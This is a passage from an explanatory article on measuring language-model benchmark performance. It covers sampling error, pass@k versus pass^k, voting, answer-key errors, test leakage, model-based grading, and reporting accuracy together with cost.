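where V is the variance of the success rates across problems and S is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), with pᵢ the success rate on problem i.

Suppose a model always solves 18 of 30 problems and solves each of the other 12 half the time. Its expected score is 80%, the variance in solve rate between problems (V) is 0.06, and the average sampling variance within a problem (S) is 0.10. The standard error is 7.3 points with one sample per problem and 4.5 with 64. More samples would hardly reduce it further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of problems. For someone who cares only about these 30 problems, that uncertainty doesn't matter, and the standard error is 5.8 points with one sample per problem and 0.7 with 64.

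The average over 64 samples is still about 80%. A vote over the same 64 samples would score almost 100% if the wrong answers were scattered. Both evaluations take 64 calls per problem, but a user needs one call to get the averaged accuracy and 64 to get the voted accuracy. Scores should therefore be compared by the number of calls that go into each answer, not the number researchers made to measure accuracy.

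Repeated runs are still needed with greedy decoding. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Agents That Matter* that commercial models can give different outputs even at a temperature of zero. They ran each of their systems five times and averaged both accuracy and cost.

### Coverage without a way to check answers

A user can turn coverage into correct answers only with some way to recognize them. On AIME, which has only 1,000 possible answers, a program that guesses at random has a pass@1 of 0.1%, but its coverage is 63% with 1,000 guesses and over 99.9% with 10,000. The guesses don't help a user who can't tell which one is correct.

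When an outside system checks every answer, extra samples can raise a score without any method for choosing among them. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where a judging system tests each submitted program. With 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points when tests and a scoring model chose the submissions, while random selection would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, because the judging system identified the correct programs. Contestants are allowed only 50 submissions, so 213 is the score to compare with theirs.

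### Being right every time

Some users need a correct answer on every attempt, which pass@1 does not measure. Pass^k is the share of problems for which all k attempts are correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In the first section's made-up table, coverage with two samples is 50%, but the chance that both samples are correct averages 3%.

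Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used this kind of score on 544 easy questions about text and images, grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants. A model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly in repeated attempts. The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. For each of the 18 models, the stricter score was 7.6 to 80.1 points below the share of families it could pass at least once in four tries.

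Four attempts at each of four variants make 16 answers. If mistakes were spread evenly, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the failures are concentrated in certain families.

These results do not measure how reliable models are at mathematics, because 73% of the wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception and only 12 of the questions test plain arithmetic. The scores also probably understate reliability on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries.

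The choice of score can also change the ranking of current models. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models three times on 226 questions about satellite images and reports how often each was right. Those counts give the following scores, in percent:

| Model | Right all three times | Average of single attempts | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.0 | 86.9 | 93.4 |
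| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81.4 | 83.9 | 86.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 41.2 | 62.1 | 77.9 |

Opus is the most consistent. Sonnet has the highest coverage, but by only five questions. Haiku gets more than three quarters of the questions right at least once but fewer than half right every time.

Voting can improve consistency more than average accuracy suggests. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 10%. A vote over five samples is right 99% of the time. The chance of four correct results in a row rises from 66% with single samples to 97% with votes. If the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, voting makes the system consistently wrong.

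### Wrong labels, leaked problems and model graders

When Cobbe and colleagues had annotators solve GSM8K problems again, the answers still disagreed on 1.7% of them, which they took as an estimate of the share with serious errors or ambiguities. On the 1,319 test problems, that rate would mean about 22 problems, almost as many as the 28 that separate Orca-Math from the guided search. Differences between scores near 98% may therefore depend largely on which model happens to match a faulty answer key.

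Wrong labels matter less for rankings when they affect all systems alike. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions, and no model matched the answer key on 107 of them. On 94 of those 107, at least eight models gave the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107, and for another 60 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 questions left the order of the twelve models unchanged. This check is imperfect because Claude Opus 5.5 may share the mistakes of the models it checks.

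Leaked test problems are harder to correct for. A model that learned a test answer during training can give it on the first try, which raises pass@1 and leaves voting less room to help. Leakage can therefore distort comparisons of methods as well as models. Using new or private problems reduces the risk. xAI tested Grok 3 on AIME 2025 within a week of the contest's release. Google keeps 432 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* private, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

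Grading can also differ between studies. Mitra and colleagues had GPT-4 extract Orca-Math's final answers and compare them with the key. A model can recognize answers in unusual formats that a simple program would miss, but it can also accept wrong ones. If a is the true accuracy, r the share of correct answers that the grader rejects and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

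If Orca-Math's true accuracy were 84.7%, GPT-4 would have had to accept about one in seven of its wrong answers, and reject no correct ones, to produce the reported 86.8%. That is unlikely when grading is mostly comparing two numbers, so grading errors probably do not explain the whole gap, though they could easily explain a difference of a few tenths of a point. Running the same grader on both systems' outputs would remove most of the doubt.

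### Reporting accuracy together with cost

Kapoor and colleagues argue that accuracy alone cannot show progress, because anyone can raise it by running a model more often. They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. Three published systems, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, use the test results to debug or revise their programs. The simplest alternatives called the model again, up to five times, whenever a program failed the tests.

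One of these alternatives, which raised the temperature with each retry, was about as accurate as the best published system. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than it did, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Another alternative started with a small, cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only after a failure. It cost less than half as much as LDB. The papers on the three published systems did not present cost as a main result, so readers could not tell whether the accuracy came from the design or from the extra model calls. For math problems without tests, the corresponding baseline is a majority vote at the same cost.

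Kapoor and colleagues propose plotting accuracy against cost and looking for the Pareto frontier, the systems for which no other option is both cheaper and more accurate. They also count mixtures of systems as options. If one system scores 70% at $1 and another scores 90% at $5, sending half the problems to each gives 80% at $3. A third system that scores 78% at $3 is therefore not on the frontier, even though neither of the other two is both cheaper and more accurate.

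A single call to Orca-Math is more accurate than either *TinyGSM*'s 48 samples or the guided search and, by the earlier estimates for the GSM8K systems, uses less computation. A single *TinyGSM* solution is still a reasonable choice when very little computation is available, because it uses less than a fifth as much as a call to Orca-Math.

The best unit for comparing methods depends on the purpose. Prices change and differ between providers, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing methods use a more stable measure, such as computation. Customers care about the price in dollars, and substitutes such as parameter count can mislead them. In June 2024, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although the two models use about the same number of parameters for each token.

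*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) puts the proposal into practice by recording both accuracy and cost for every run. The most expensive model was on the accuracy-cost frontier in only one of nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, was on it in seven. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in only one benchmark when cost was measured in dollars, but in three of eight when tokens were counted instead. Reporting tokens as well as dollars lets readers apply current prices. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for testing changes to coding agents, also reports a score and a cost for each evaluation, so that developers can recognize a cheaper system with the same accuracy as an improvement.

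Other settings can matter as much as the number of samples. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles, in one test setup and 99.9% in another. The difference came from the software that connected the model to the test.

### What a score should state

- the number of solutions and verifier calls behind each answer, and the rule for choosing the answer
- the number of problems, the margin of error and the number of runs in the average
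- the model version, the reasoning setting, the token limit and any tools
- the method of extracting and grading answers, and any problems left out
- whether the model could have seen the problems during training
- the tokens and the cost per problem, with the date of the prices

For *TinyGSM*, the first part of such a statement would report an accuracy of 81.5% ± 2.1 points on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, using 96 model calls per answer. A 1.3-billion-parameter generator produces 48 Python solutions for each problem, and a verifier of the same size scores each solution once.
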